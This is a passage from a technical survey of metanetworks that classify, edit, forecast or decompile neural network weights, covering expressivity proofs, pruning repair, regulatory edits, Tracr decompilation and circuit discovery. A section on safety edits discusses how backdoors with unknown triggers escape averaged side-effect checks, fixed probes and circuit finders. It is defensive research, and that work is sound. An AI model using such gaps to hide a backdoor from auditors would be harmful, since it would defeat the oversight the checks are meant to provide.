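Dayan and colleagues proved that DWSNets, both versions of the NFN, the GMNs of Lim and colleagues, and NG-GNN can approximate exactly the same maps, though their designs look quite different. The proof links the designs in a cycle, showing how the layers of each can imitate those of the next, and places no limit on the metanetworks' size. NFTs have the same power when all the biases within each hidden layer differ, but are an exception for some input networks in which neurons share a bias. The theorem does not cover metanetworks that also respect rescaling, such as ScaleGMN, because they have a different symmetry group.

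Trained INRs almost never have two exactly equal biases, so expressive power can't explain why the NFT's error is more than twice that of DWSNets. The gap must have other causes, such as the size of the metanetworks or how well they train.

DWSNets are universal for function-to-label targets, meaning they can approximate any continuous target that depends only on the function the input network computes. Navon and colleagues had already proved that a DWSNet can approximate the input network's output on any chosen input. Therefore, if two weight settings compute different functions, some DWSNet gives them different outputs. Universality then follows from Pacini and colleagues' general theorem about equivariant networks.

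This result covers networks C and D, the pair with differently weighted duplicate neurons. A DWSNet exists that predicts almost the same accuracy for both, but the design doesn't guarantee that a trained DWSNet will do so. It would have to learn from examples that C and D are equivalent.

### Sorting neurons by their biases

Dayan and colleagues say that a network is in *general position* if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases. Networks that violate this condition form a set of measure zero, so random initialisation and ordinary training are unlikely to produce one.

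When the neurons' biases are all distinct, sorting by bias puts the neurons in a unique order. In the two-neuron example, setting A lists the neuron with bias −1 first and setting B lists the neuron with bias 4 first, but sorting turns both into the list 2, −1, 3, −1, 4, 5, followed by the output bias. A DWSNet can approximate this sorting, and an ordinary MLP can then approximate any continuous function of the sorted list. This proves universality for weights-to-label targets.

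For weights-to-weights targets, the construction attaches the full sorted list to every weight as extra features. A small MLP then maps this list and the weight's current value to its new value. The arguments use only part of the DWSNets layer, which is consistent with the good results of Navon and colleagues' reduced version. With some changes, they also apply to transformer weights.

Sorting would be fragile in practice. If two biases are 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny change to one of them can swap the two neurons' places in the list, although the network has hardly changed. The theorem avoids this problem by setting no limit on the metanetwork's size.

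Without distinct biases, universality for these targets can fail. Take two networks, each with two hidden layers of four neurons. All the weights and biases match except for the weights between the hidden layers:

| | Weights between the hidden layers, row by row | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| One ring of eight neurons | (1,1,0,0), (0,1,1,0), (0,0,1,1), (1,0,0,1) | 3 |
| Two rings of four neurons | (1,1,0,0), (1,1,0,0), (0,0,1,1), (0,0,1,1) | 2 |

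Message passing can't distinguish the two networks if, within each hidden layer, every neuron has the same bias and the same connections to the network's inputs or outputs. It can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two rings of three for the same reason. So no GMN can predict the rank of the matrix connecting the two hidden layers, and neither can the equivalent designs. The proof by Dayan and colleagues uses a similar pair. The two networks compute the same function, because if each neuron in the first hidden layer outputs h, every neuron in the second receives 2h, whichever matrix connects them. The failure is therefore harmless for function-to-label targets.

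Equal biases become common when a network stores its numbers at low precision. An 8-bit format has only 256 possible values, so a layer of 512 neurons must contain some with equal biases. Dayan and colleagues suggest that heavily compressed networks may need more expressive metanetworks. Networks without biases would need another way to order their neurons, and the theory extends to several alternatives.

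### One bend cannot become two

Function-to-function editing has a limit that no metanetwork can avoid if the edited network must keep its original architecture. A network with one input and one hidden ReLU neuron computes

y = v·ReLU(wx + b) + c.

The graph of a network with one hidden ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a single bend and a sloping straight line on the other. Suppose the input network computes f(x) = ReLU(x − 1), and the edit should add the function's mirror image, giving f(x) + f(−x). For x between −3 and 3, the desired function falls from 2 to 0, stays at 0 from −1 to 1, and rises to 2 again. It has two bends, so no values of the network's parameters v, w, b and c can produce it.

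Every possible edit has a worst-case error of at least 1, because the output of a network with one hidden neuron either never falls or never rises as x increases. If it never falls, its output at −3 is at most its output at 0. A worst-case error below 1 would require an output above 1 at −3 and below 1 at 0, which is impossible. If it never rises, the same argument applies to 0 and 3. A network that outputs 1 everywhere achieves the minimum error of 1.

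Larger ReLU networks can have more straight or flat pieces in their graphs, but any fixed architecture limits the number. Dayan and colleagues use this limit to prove that for every fixed ReLU architecture, some continuous edits are impossible. One of their examples is zooming out of a picture stored as an INR, where the edited INR has to encode the original scene at a smaller size, along with new surroundings.

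A larger architecture removes the limit. Dayan and colleagues proved that for any continuous edit and any suitable set of functions, metanetworks can approximate the edit if the input networks are large enough and in general position. The input and output networks still share an architecture, so even a simple input function must be represented by a large network. The proof uses a finite collection of reference functions, chosen so that every desired result is close to at least one. Each reference function is built into the edited network as a parallel subnetwork, and the metanetwork sets how much each contributes. A rich set of pictures could require an enormous number of subnetworks, so the proof shows that these edits are possible but doesn't give a practical way to make them.

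### Predicting several networks at once

The same paper proposes a practical remedy, which is to predict k networks instead of one and average their outputs. The last layer of the metanetwork produces k new values for each weight. For the mirror-image edit, two networks are enough. One computes 2·ReLU(x − 1), the other computes 2·ReLU(−x − 1), and their average is exactly the desired function.

On the digit-thickening benchmark, using eight output networks lowered the squared error of DWSNets from 0.0229 to 0.0136 and that of the GMN from 0.0196 to 0.0106, without adding parameters to the metanetworks. The GMN's error is 34% below the previous best of 0.0160, even though that system also used gradients. Because these errors are squared, the typical pixel error is only about 19% lower.

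The average of eight networks is equivalent to one network eight times as wide, so the edited INR takes up about eight times the space. Dayan and colleagues attribute the gain to this extra capacity. They may be right, but their proof of the limit is for ReLU networks, while these INRs use sine activations, and a thick digit isn't obviously harder to encode than a thin one. Part of the gain may come from the averaging itself, since averaging several predictions often lowers the error.

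In slides for their conference talk, Dayan and colleagues conclude that symmetry does not weaken permutation-equivariant models. That is a fair summary of what these models can represent, but the paper leaves open whether training finds the right coefficients and whether a trained metanetwork works on new networks. These questions matter more to anyone who wants to use a metanetwork to edit weights, and so far only experiments have addressed them.

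### Repairing pruned ResNets

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* tests its editor, H-GMN, on 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A simple rule removes a network's smallest weights, and H-GMN then adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. The training loss is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the class probabilities of the original network and those of the pruned and edited one. This divergence is 0 when the probabilities agree and has a fixed maximum. Training needs images but no labels, and the trained editor needs only the weights.

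Pooling makes H-GMN practical to run but complicates editing. After a layer's neurons have merged into one node, that node's features can't specify a different correction for each neuron. H-GMN therefore copies the pooled features back to every neuron and joins them to that neuron's features from before pooling. A last round of message passing uses both to compute the corrections. Every neuron in the layer receives the same summary regardless of order, so the edit stays equivariant. Finally, H-GMN resets the removed weights to zero.

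The edit took about 60 milliseconds per network. To see what it was worth, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues fine-tuned 1,200 pruned test networks without the edit and counted the steps until they had caught up:

| Weights kept | Steps to match the edit's accuracy | Steps to match its divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 10 | 15 |
| 50% | About 50 | 100 |
| 20% | About 200 | 200 |

Each step uses 128 photographs, so 200 steps amount to about half a pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. Such brief fine-tuning probably takes seconds on a modern GPU, whereas training the editor required over a thousand ResNet training runs. The edit would be worthwhile for someone who prunes many similar networks, or who has the weights but no suitable photographs.

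The edit can also serve as a starting point for fine-tuning. When 20% of weights were kept, networks fine-tuned from the edit had lost half as much accuracy after 1,500 steps as those fine-tuned from plain pruning. The gap in divergence was still narrowing at that point. With milder pruning, both starting points led to the same accuracy. H-GMN repaired networks better than a flat GMN at intermediate pruning levels, but the two performed nearly identically at the extremes.

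### Editing networks to meet a requirement

A repaired network only has to behave as it did before. Regulators and auditors may instead want a specific change. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025), in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, trained graph metanetworks to make such changes by minimising

d(f_θ, f_θ′) + λ·r(θ′),

averaged over a collection of networks. The preservation term d is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs before and after the edit. The requirement term r measures how far the edited network is from meeting the requirement, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term needs an example of a correct edit, which makes the training unsupervised. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tried three requirements:

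| Requirement | What r measures |
|---|---|
| Data minimisation | The number of input features the network uses |
| Bias mitigation | The largest gap in error rates between groups |
| Pruning | The number of weights kept |

The bias measure, r, compares true positive rates and false positive rates between groups. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of high earners among men and 60% among women, and wrongly labels 10% of the remaining men and 4% of the remaining women as high earners. The gaps are 20 and 6 percentage points, so r is the larger gap, 0.20.

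Counts of features, weights or wrong answers are whole numbers, so they provide no gradient for training. The metanetwork therefore also computes smooth versions of these quantities, such as a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly to keep a feature, and learns from their gradients.

The input networks were small MLPs with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons. Some predicted income from US census records, and others predicted how customers responded to a bank's marketing. Each group held 12,000 networks, saved at three points in each of 4,000 training runs, with varied activation functions and connections. The editors learned from records that the input networks had not trained on, and the tests used new networks and new records.

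When removing the same number of input features, the metanetwork changed a classifier's outputs less than a standard method that ranks the features, drops the least important and retrains the network. Its advantage grew with the number of features removed. On the census networks, it also changed outputs less than standard bias corrections that left the same gap, and it reached smaller gaps than two of them could. In the pruning test, it beat all the baselines, and it performed nearly as well with only a quarter of the training networks.

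An edit took about 0.03 seconds, compared with about 32 seconds for feature selection with retraining and 0.08 to 4.36 seconds for the bias corrections. The simplest pruning rules were faster than the editor but damaged the networks more. These times exclude training the editor and the thousands of networks it learned from.

One experiment applied a data-minimisation editor and then a separately trained pruning editor. Across 30 combinations with different values of λ, the pair did better than the best conventional methods used in sequence. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues take this as evidence that the first edit has no harmful side effects. The result shows that the edited networks still look enough like ordinary ones for the second editor to work, but they could still behave badly on unusual inputs.

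Each editor handles networks for only one prediction task. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues recommend against fully automated editing and want experts to evaluate the edited networks before deployment.

### Forecasting future weights

Weights often follow fairly predictable paths during training, so a metanetwork can save time by predicting their later values. In *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, Knyazev and colleagues built a graph metanetwork called NiNo to do this. Adam, the standard optimiser, trains a network for 1,000 steps. NiNo then reads five snapshots of the weights, taken 200 steps apart, and predicts the weights at a later point. Training continues from the predicted weights, and the cycle repeats.

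This kind of editing does have correct answers to learn from, because finished training runs contain the later weights. NiNo learned from 1,000 runs on four small tasks by minimising the difference between predicted and actual weight changes. A single trained NiNo can predict different distances ahead, and it makes shorter jumps towards the end of training, when weights change little. With jumps of constant length, the average saving in training steps fell from 48.9% to 40.8%.

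The next table shows how many fewer steps each method needed to match the performance of Adam alone. NiNo was not trained on either of the two individual tasks.

| Forecasting method | CIFAR-100 classifier | WikiText language model | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight separately | 37.8% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| NiNo with the older attention graph | 37.8% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| NiNo | 44.3% | 48.1% | 48.9% |

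Most of the saving doesn't require information about how neurons connect. Adding that information as a graph increases the saving by about 9 percentage points on average, but only if the graph represents attention heads correctly. With the older graph, NiNo did worse on average than the method that treats each weight separately.

NiNo was trained on networks of at most 1.6 million parameters. On larger language models, it saved around 40% of the training steps at 7 million parameters, 15% at 29 million and 30% at 111 million. The largest model also had a different design, similar to Llama 3. NiNo's forecasts carry over to larger models to some extent, but the saving is hard to predict from size alone.

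### Learned optimisers

A learned optimiser replaces Adam at every step instead of making an occasional jump. Knyazev and colleagues took one that Kofinas and colleagues had trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested it in runs longer than the original 1,000 steps. It was the best method on the Fashion-MNIST task it had been trained on. On a CIFAR-10 task, it overfitted, reducing the error on the training photographs without a matching improvement on new ones. On most of their tasks, it never reached Adam's accuracy.

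A version of NiNo trained on the same Fashion-MNIST task did well on the CIFAR-10 task. Knyazev and colleagues suggest that it transferred because Adam still takes most of the steps and NiNo's input comes from the new task's own training run. Learned optimisers are also harder to train, since each training example involves many consecutive updates, and they add computation to every step. This evidence covers only one pretrained optimiser, so one trained on many tasks might still transfer better.

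### What a safety edit would require

A targeted safety edit would remove one specified behaviour, such as a backdoor, and leave everything else unchanged. Both effects would also need to be tested on networks and inputs that the editor had not learned from. Among these experiments, bias mitigation comes closest, because it has a specified target and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues measured both the remaining gap and the change in outputs on new networks and new records.

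However, their check for side effects is an average, which can hide rare but serious changes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 1 bit, so completely reversing a classifier's answer on one input in 1,000 adds at most 0.001 bits to the average. Inputs that never occur in the data add nothing. If the data contains no triggered images, the preservation term neither protects a backdoor nor helps to remove it. The requirement term would have to cover the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't know. The universality theorems don't help, because they assume the target has already been specified.

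The pruning experiments have a similar gap, because they measured accuracy and agreement with the original network only on ordinary photographs. They did not test whether the repaired networks still handled corrupted images or whether a backdoor survived. Errors matter less in forecasting, where the next 1,000 steps of training can correct a poor jump, than in a single edit to a finished network, which is not trained further.

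The poisoned ResNet-18s from *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* would be good for a real test of weight editing. The paper uses them only for detection, but an editor could be trained to modify a poisoned network's weights so that its outputs match its clean twin's on both clean and triggered images. The test would need a kind of trigger absent from the editor's training, and separate checks on each class and on corrupted images.

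## Recovering programs and circuits from weights

The metanetworks described so far output a score, a label or a new set of weights, but someone interpreting a network wants to know how it turns inputs into outputs. For example, the two-neuron network in setting A outputs 20 for x = 2. An explanation might be that the first neuron is active above x = 0.5 and adds 3(2x − 1), the second is active below x = 4 and adds 5(4 − x), and the output is their sum plus 1. This identifies the parts, what each computes and how they combine. It also predicts the effect of changes to the network. For instance, it correctly predicts that deleting the second neuron lowers the output at x = 2 from 20 to 10.

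A metanetwork can predict properties well without representing any of this, as H-GMN did when it ranked ResNets by accuracy without its neuron-level step. To test for this problem directly, Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, reset 400,000 of the 1.2 million weights in a small pretrained image classifier and retrained 60,000 copies, each to recognise one of 1,000 classes. A plain transformer then predicted the class from the retrained weights. The right class was among its top ten predictions for 47% of networks, and for 86.2% after Atkinson added up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the training data.

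Atkinson then scrambled the neurons of some networks without moving their outgoing weights, like the incorrect swap in the two-neuron example, so only the per-layer statistics stayed the same. The reader's accuracy fell as more layers were scrambled, but with one scrambled layer it was still far above chance. So the reader had learned something about how neurons connect, but it also relied on statistics that have little to do with the computation. On networks trained to recognise two classes, it ranked both classes in its top ten only 8.1% of the time.

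Training a metanetwork to explain other networks requires thousands of networks whose explanations are already known. These are hard to collect, so *Pre training meta models for interpretability*, a Cambridge thesis, tested property prediction instead. An easier method is to start with an explanation and build a network to fit it.

### RASP and Tracr

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so a transformer can run any RASP program. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues then wrote *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of such a transformer. It uses five operations:

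| Operation | What it does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition | Attention head |
| Aggregate | Averages a sequence over the marked positions | Attention head and feed-forward layer |
| SelectorWidth | Counts the marked positions | Attention head and feed-forward layer |
| Map | Applies a function to each value | Feed-forward layer |
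| SequenceMap | Applies a function to pairs of values from two sequences | Feed-forward layer |

Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, works through a program that counts how often each letter of a word occurs. It has two lines:

same = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = SelectorWidth(same)

For "hello", Select marks two positions for each l and one for every other letter, so the output is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. In the compiled transformer, an attention head divides its attention equally among the matching letters and a marker at the start of the text. If a letter occurs n times, the marker gets a share of 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for h and 1/3 for l. A feed-forward layer then converts that share into the count.

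It is hard to tell whether an interpretation of an ordinary transformer is right, because nobody knows in advance which program the transformer has learned. With a compiled transformer, researchers can check the interpretation against the source program.

### Decompiling compiled transformers

A metanetwork can learn to reverse the Tracr compiler by generating RASP code from the weights Tracr produces. Atkinson reports that Langosco and colleagues used metanetworks for this and for detecting backdoors in image models. Baker's thesis, which Langosco supervised, describes a code-generating system in detail.

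Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled about 533,000 of them. They adapted the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. An encoder reads the weights as a sequence, one matrix per token, with each matrix flattened into a list and labelled with its shape, position and role. A decoder writes the program, using four tokens per line for the operation and its inputs. They tested it on 1,000 further programs in two ways:

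| Result | Shown the correct program so far | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function | 41% | 73% |

The paper's headline figures, over 30% exact and over 70% equivalent, come from different columns. In the first column, the decoder receives the correct preceding tokens when it predicts each token. This is impossible when the program is unknown, so the second column is the fair test of a decompiler.

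Even the 73% figure may somewhat overstate how well the decoder recovers programs. Among 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program. If a few simple functions are very common, the decoder can sometimes output a wrong program that computes the right function. About 5% of the 10,000 were exact duplicates of others. The training set is over 50 times larger than this sample, so it probably contains exact copies of more than 5% of the test programs.

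Baker's reader and Thurnherr and Riesen's both flatten the matrices into lists, and neither has symmetry built in. This matters little on compiled weights, because Tracr is deterministic and always puts the parts of a given program in the same order. Because the readers are trained only on that order, they would probably fail if someone reordered a compiled network's neurons.

### From compiled to trained weights

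Compiled weights are far simpler than trained ones. Tracr gives each possible value of a variable, such as "token = h" or "count = 2", its own dimension in the residual stream. Each layer reads and writes only the dimensions it needs, so most weights are zero. Tracr might store three letters as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A trained network might store them in two dimensions, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and use the same dimensions for other variables too. No single dimension then represents a letter, and it isn't obvious what any one weight does.

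Baker points out that hand-written rules could decompile Tracr's output but would help little with a conventionally trained model. Baker therefore tried two kinds of network with more realistic weights. A "compressed" network keeps the compiled layers but squeezes the residual stream through a learned matrix, which mixes the variables. A "natural" network starts from random weights and learns to imitate the compiled network's output at every layer.

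| Input networks | Number of networks | Tokens correct | Programs at least 90% correct | Programs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | About 900,000 | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Baker calls the last result impressive, given that training set all the weights. It is hard to judge without a baseline, though.

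Every unused input slot in a line holds a padding token, so a reader that had learned only the usual form of a program would get many tokens right, and Baker gives no score for such a reader. But the scoring is also harsh in one respect, because if the reader misses a line, every later line counts as wrong. Baker found Map operations the hardest to decode, and the reader often missed ones that the compiler had merged into the same feed-forward layer as something else. The natural networks also differ in neuron order because each starts from random weights. Baker expected copies with reordered neurons to help but did not have time to try them.

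Better evidence on trained transformers now comes from a method that doesn't use a metanetwork. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) rewrites a trained transformer's computation as a RASP program, then prunes the parts that have no causal effect on its behaviour. This produced short, readable programs from some small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. Another option is to have a general-purpose language model do the decompiling.

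### Learning to find circuits

A *circuit* is a small set of a network's components and connections that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. It is a less complete explanation than a program because it doesn't specify what each component computes. Researchers usually search for a circuit from scratch for every network and behaviour. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which trains a graph neural network on cases with known circuits and applies it to new ones.

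The nodes of their graph are attention heads and feed-forward layers instead of neurons. Any later component can read an earlier one's output from the residual stream, so an edge joins each component to every later one. Each behaviour is tested with pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. To test a proposed circuit, one runs the network on the clean prompt but replaces the messages on all edges outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. If the network behaves as before, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.

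GCL needs activations and gradients as well as weights. For an edge from component s to component t, it multiplies the matrix s uses to write to the stream by the matrix t uses to read from it. Applying this product to the activations of s gives the message on the edge. For each edge, GCL takes these activations and messages for both prompts, and gradients, which measure how sensitive the result is to small changes. The user therefore has to run the network on suitable prompts and know which behaviour to look for, so GCL would not find a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

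The GNN passes information between edges because one edge's importance can depend on another's. Suppose two pathways carry the same information and either is enough for a correct answer. Cutting either one alone leaves the score unchanged, but cutting both lowers it from 1 to 0. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. A method that tests each edge separately would miss both pathways. GCL turns every edge into a node of a second graph and links edges that can follow one another, so message passing can combine evidence about related pathways.

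The known circuits come from InterpBench, a benchmark made by compiling RASP programs with Tracr and then training new transformers to do the same computation with the same circuit, but with more natural-looking weights. Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 RASP programs from *TracrBench* and kept the 8 whose trained transformers passed their checks. They also removed many cases with duplicate circuits and grouped related programs, so that none of the 16 test cases closely resembled any of the 25 training cases.

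GCL's median AUROC for deciding which edges belong to the circuit was 0.946 on the test cases, or 0.926 without message passing. These figures use circuits of ten fixed sizes. The table shows results from a second evaluation, which uses every possible threshold, and each method's results when its circuit could be no larger than the true one. Precision is the share of chosen edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the method chose. Of the three rival methods, ACDC removes edges one by one and reruns the network, EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG averages gradients over several intermediate points.

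| Method (medians) | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The AUROC overstates how well GCL would work in practice. The median true circuit contains only 5.7% of the edges, so a detector can score well by ranking most of the irrelevant edges low, even if many of its top-ranked edges are wrong. For a true circuit of 15 edges, GCL's precision and recall correspond to choosing about 13 edges, of which 7 are correct. The older methods do better and need no training on other networks. Once trained, GCL avoids ACDC's long series of reruns, but Tan and colleagues don't claim that it saves computation compared with EAP.

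GCL transferred to new programs and circuits, including graphs with up to 1,520 edges, although the largest training graph had 262. This is encouraging given the small training set. But every network in the study came from a RASP program and the same training procedure, and none had normalisation layers, so we don't yet know whether GCL would work on an ordinary language model.

### One label per neuron or connection

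Equivariant metanetworks are well suited to producing circuit labels. The description "on below x = 4" belongs to the second neuron in setting A and to the first in setting B. A metanetwork that satisfies F(gθ) = gF(θ) automatically moves the label with the neuron. GMT-P already outputs one label per weight when it locates fine-tuned matrices, so existing designs could produce circuit labels with little change. GCL is equivariant to renumbering components, but it relies on training to handle changes of coordinates inside a component.

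Other symmetries restrict what a label can sensibly describe. A label should move with its neuron when neurons are reordered, but it shouldn't change when a ReLU neuron is rescaled. Because of the general linear symmetry, a single query dimension in an attention head has no fixed role to label, though the head as a whole does.

An equivariant metanetwork F cannot always pick out the smallest circuit sufficient for a behaviour. Suppose a network with weights θ has two identical heads, either of which is enough for the behaviour. If g swaps the heads, then gθ = θ, so F(θ) = F(gθ) = gF(θ). Both heads therefore get the same score, although the smallest sufficient circuit contains only one of them. Exact copies are rare in trained networks, but a metanetwork whose output varies smoothly with the weights will also give near-copies nearly equal scores.

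### Choosing among valid explanations

The two identical heads are a case of a more general problem, and its consequences reach beyond equivariant readers.

 

Often several explanations of a network are equally valid, and a metanetwork trained on labelled explanations learns whichever kind its labels happen to contain.

Some differences between a recovered program and the original don't affect what the program computes. A program of 15 independent lines, for example, has 15! (about 1.3 trillion) possible orders. Baker sorted the lines of every program by computational depth, then alphabetically, so that correct programs wouldn't be penalised for their order. Thurnherr and Riesen give an example in which the original program and the decoder's version differ in one function. One takes the absolute value of a count and the other replaces negative values with zero, but the results are the same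 because counts are never negative. They also note that two different programs may compile to identical weights, in which case no decoder could tell from the weights which one was the source.

The choice matters more when it determines which parts of a network count as important. With the two redundant pathways, a labeller who deletes edges one at a time, as long as the behaviour survives, will keep only one pathway, and which one depends on the order of the edges. A labeller who wants every part that can produce the behaviour will keep both. A metanetwork trained on either set of labels will copy that labeller's rule, and a high test score will show only that it copies the rule well. If the labels pick one pathway at random, the usual training loss pushes the metanetwork's scores for both pathways towards 0.5, which matches neither labeller's explanation.

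Tan and colleagues found that different standards for judging a circuit can give different results. Edge-wise Subnetwork Probing, which searches directly for a small set of edges that preserves the behaviour, matched the known circuits about as well as GCL, with an average precision of 0.509 against 0.489. But its circuits preserved the behaviour much better, scoring 0.952 against 0.820 on a measure of faithfulness. Tan and colleagues point out that a set of edges can preserve a behaviour without containing the known circuit, and they suggest training on both standards together.

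InterpBench avoids the problem of choosing labels because its networks were trained to compute in a prescribed way. Ordinary training doesn't prescribe how a network computes, and Tan and colleagues know of no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. A metanetwork trained only on RASP-derived networks may describe an ordinary network in RASP's terms even where those terms fit badly. Atkinson also points out that if we already knew the true answers for the networks we care about, we wouldn't need the metanetwork.

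Labels can also depend on which inputs the labeller considered. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) notes that a component can have different functions on different kinds of input, so a label that is right for one task may be wrong for another. The paper studies transformers in which most weights are zero, and uses an automated pipeline to test whether single weights can be understood over the whole training distribution. Labels that hold over the whole distribution would not depend on the choice of task.

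Running the network can expose a false explanation, whatever labels the metanetwork learned from. An auditor can compare a proposed program's outputs with the network's on new inputs, or cut the edges outside a proposed circuit. But these tests don't help an auditor choose between two explanations that both pass, such as the two circuits that each contain one redundant pathway. That choice depends on the purpose. One sufficient pathway may be enough to show how a network can produce an answer, but an auditor who wants to disable a behaviour needs to find every such pathway.

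## Weight readers without built-in symmetry: learned probes and language models

Running a network can do more than check an explanation that came from its weights. For some questions, it can replace reading the weights altogether. *Probing* methods feed a network a set of inputs, called probes, and pass the outputs to an ordinary classifier, which predicts the property of interest:

prediction = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ)).

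Here f is the input network, p₁ to pₖ are the probes and C is the classifier. Kofinas and colleagues used probes as extra features for a graph metanetwork, but probes also work on their own. Large language models may also be an alternative to equivariant metanetworks, since they can take in weights as plain lists of numbers.

### Why probes don't need equivariance

Suppose the probes are 0, 2 and 5. Setting A of the two-neuron network and the reordered setting B both output 21, 20 and 28. Networks C, D and E, with their duplicate and dead neurons, give the same outputs, although no reordering or rescaling turns one of them into another. The incorrect swap computes a different function and gives 13, 22 and 46.

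An equivariant design covers only the symmetries its designers built in. ScaleGMN added rescaling, GMT-GL added the general linear symmetry, and rotary position embeddings would require another redesign. Probes cover all of these at once, because a change to the weights that preserves the network's function can't change its outputs. Probes only need the network's inputs and outputs to keep their order and meaning.

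### ProbeGen

Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, first tried the simplest version, in which training adjusts each probe directly. It performed about as well as NG-T, the graph transformer of Kofinas and colleagues, on most of the tests. But the learned probes were no better than random ones. On the Fashion-MNIST INRs, 128 random points gave 85.6% accuracy, while 128 learned points gave 80.8%. The learned probes had probably overfitted to the training networks.

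Their remedy, ProbeGen, uses a shared generator G to produce each probe pᵢ = G(zᵢ) from a short learned code zᵢ. The generator is a stack of linear layers with no activation functions between them. Such a stack can't express more than a single linear layer, but earlier work suggests that training it favours simpler solutions. For image classifiers, the layers are convolutions, which encourage neighbouring pixels to vary together.

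| Reader | MNIST INRs | Fashion-MNIST INRs | Small CIFAR-10 CNNs (tau) | CNN Wild Park (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| NG-T, no probes | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| NG-T, 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain probing, 128 probes | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen, 128 probes | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

ProbeGen has the best result in every column, even when NG-T, an equivariant reader, has the same number of probes. On the CNN Wild Park, ProbeGen misordered about 3% of pairs, compared with 6% for NG-T with probes. It also needed far less computation, about 3.4 billion operations for a batch of 64 small CNNs, compared with 95 billion for NG-T. Two years later, UWE classified 85.3% of the Fashion-MNIST INRs correctly with 64 probes, still slightly below the 86.1% that ProbeGen had reached with the same number.

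The INR result is easy to explain, because probing an INR amounts to sampling its image at 128 points. ProbeGen's success at ranking classifiers by accuracy also has a fairly simple explanation. Accurate classifiers tend to give sharper probabilities, even on strange inputs. A model given only the spread of the probabilities on each probe reached a tau of 0.877, higher than NG-T reached from the weights alone.

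Most papers on equivariant metanetworks use these same benchmarks. ProbeGen's results suggest that there is no good reason to classify INRs or rank small CNNs by reading their weights when one can run the networks.

But probes have limits that make the case for equivariant readers stronger on some tasks. Kahana and colleagues acknowledge that probes can't produce an edit or a label for each weight, and that they don't work if the outputs mean different things in different networks, as in a collection of classifiers with different classes. Training also requires gradients through many input networks at once, which takes a lot of compute when the networks are large. And a fixed set of probes will probably miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

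### ProbeX and shared ancestors

ProbeX, from Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, reduces the cost by probing a single weight matrix X instead of the whole network. Each probe uₗ is a learned list of numbers. ProbeX multiplies it by X, shortens the response with a shared matrix V, applies ReLU, and encodes the result with a small matrix Mₗ. A last matrix T turns the sum of the encodings into a prediction:

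y = T Σₗ Mₗ ReLU(VᵀXuₗ).

Probing one layer loses the invariance to neuron order that probing the whole network provides. Reordering the layer's neurons changes X to PX and the response from Xuₗ to PXuₗ. The response's entries are then multiplied by the wrong entries of V, so the prediction can change.

ProbeX works without built-in symmetry because the networks it reads share a common ancestor. Horwitz and colleagues call a group of networks fine-tuned from the same original a *Model Tree*. To test how much ancestry matters, they trained 500 small ResNets from one starting network, itself trained for only one epoch (one pass through its data), and another 500 from separate random starts. Each ResNet learned 25 of 50 image classes, and a linear reader then predicted which ones. It was right 84.4% of the time on the networks with a shared start and 50.2% of the time on the others, where chance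 is 50%.

Adding training examples from other trees lowered accuracy on the first tree from 84.4% (350 networks, all from that tree) to 72.4% (1,400 networks from four trees).

Shared ancestry is common. Among about 250,000 models on Hugging Face with a recorded ancestor, 20 trees accounted for half. Horwitz and colleagues therefore train one ProbeX per tree, which takes under ten minutes for a single layer. They tested it on 4,000 fine-tuned image classifiers from four trees. Each classifier was trained on 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and the task was again to identify those classes.

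| Tree | StatNN | Linear reader of one layer | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 84.2% |
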